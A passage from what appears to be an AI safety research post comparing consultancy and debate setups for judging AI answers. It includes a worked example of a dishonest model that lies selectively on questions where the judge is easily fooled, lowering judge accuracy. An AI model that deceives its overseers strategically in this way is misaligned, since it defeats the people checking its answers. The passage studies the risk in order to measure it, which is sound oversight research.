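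| Wrong | False | A consultant who is sincerely mistaken | 185 |
| Wrong | True | A consultant defending a truth it doesn't believe | 185 |

Open consultancy covers the honest consultant and the sincerely mistaken one. Assigned consultancy covers all four groups, but its result for false answers mixes 967 probable lies with 185 honest mistakes. Separating them would show how well a judge detects each. In some of the 967 cases, the model will have picked the correct answer by luck, since blind guessing between two options is right half the time.

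*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses assigned answers but avoids showing the judge only the wrong side, which happens half the time in ordinary consultancy. In its double consultancy, a consultant argues for each answer separately and the judge reads both cases together. The consultants never reply to each other, so comparing double consultancy with debate isolates the value of refutation. Ensembled consultancy is similar, except that the judge scores each case separately and the researchers combine the scores.

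These designs still don't let a dishonest model choose when to lie, because they assign false answers regardless of how easily the judge would believe them. Suppose a judge accepts true answers 88% of the time, and accepts false ones 10% of the time on half the questions and 70% of the time on the other half. Her accuracy would be 74% in assigned consultancy, the same as in the human experiments of 2023. It would fall to 59% if the model told the truth on the first half and lied on the second.

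Researchers could estimate this lower figure with ordinary assigned consultancies. They would run several false-answer sessions on each question, use some to find the questions on which the consultant most often fools the judge, and measure the judge's accuracy on those questions in the remaining sessions. They would need separate sessions for the measurement because the consultant may have just been lucky on some of the selected questions.
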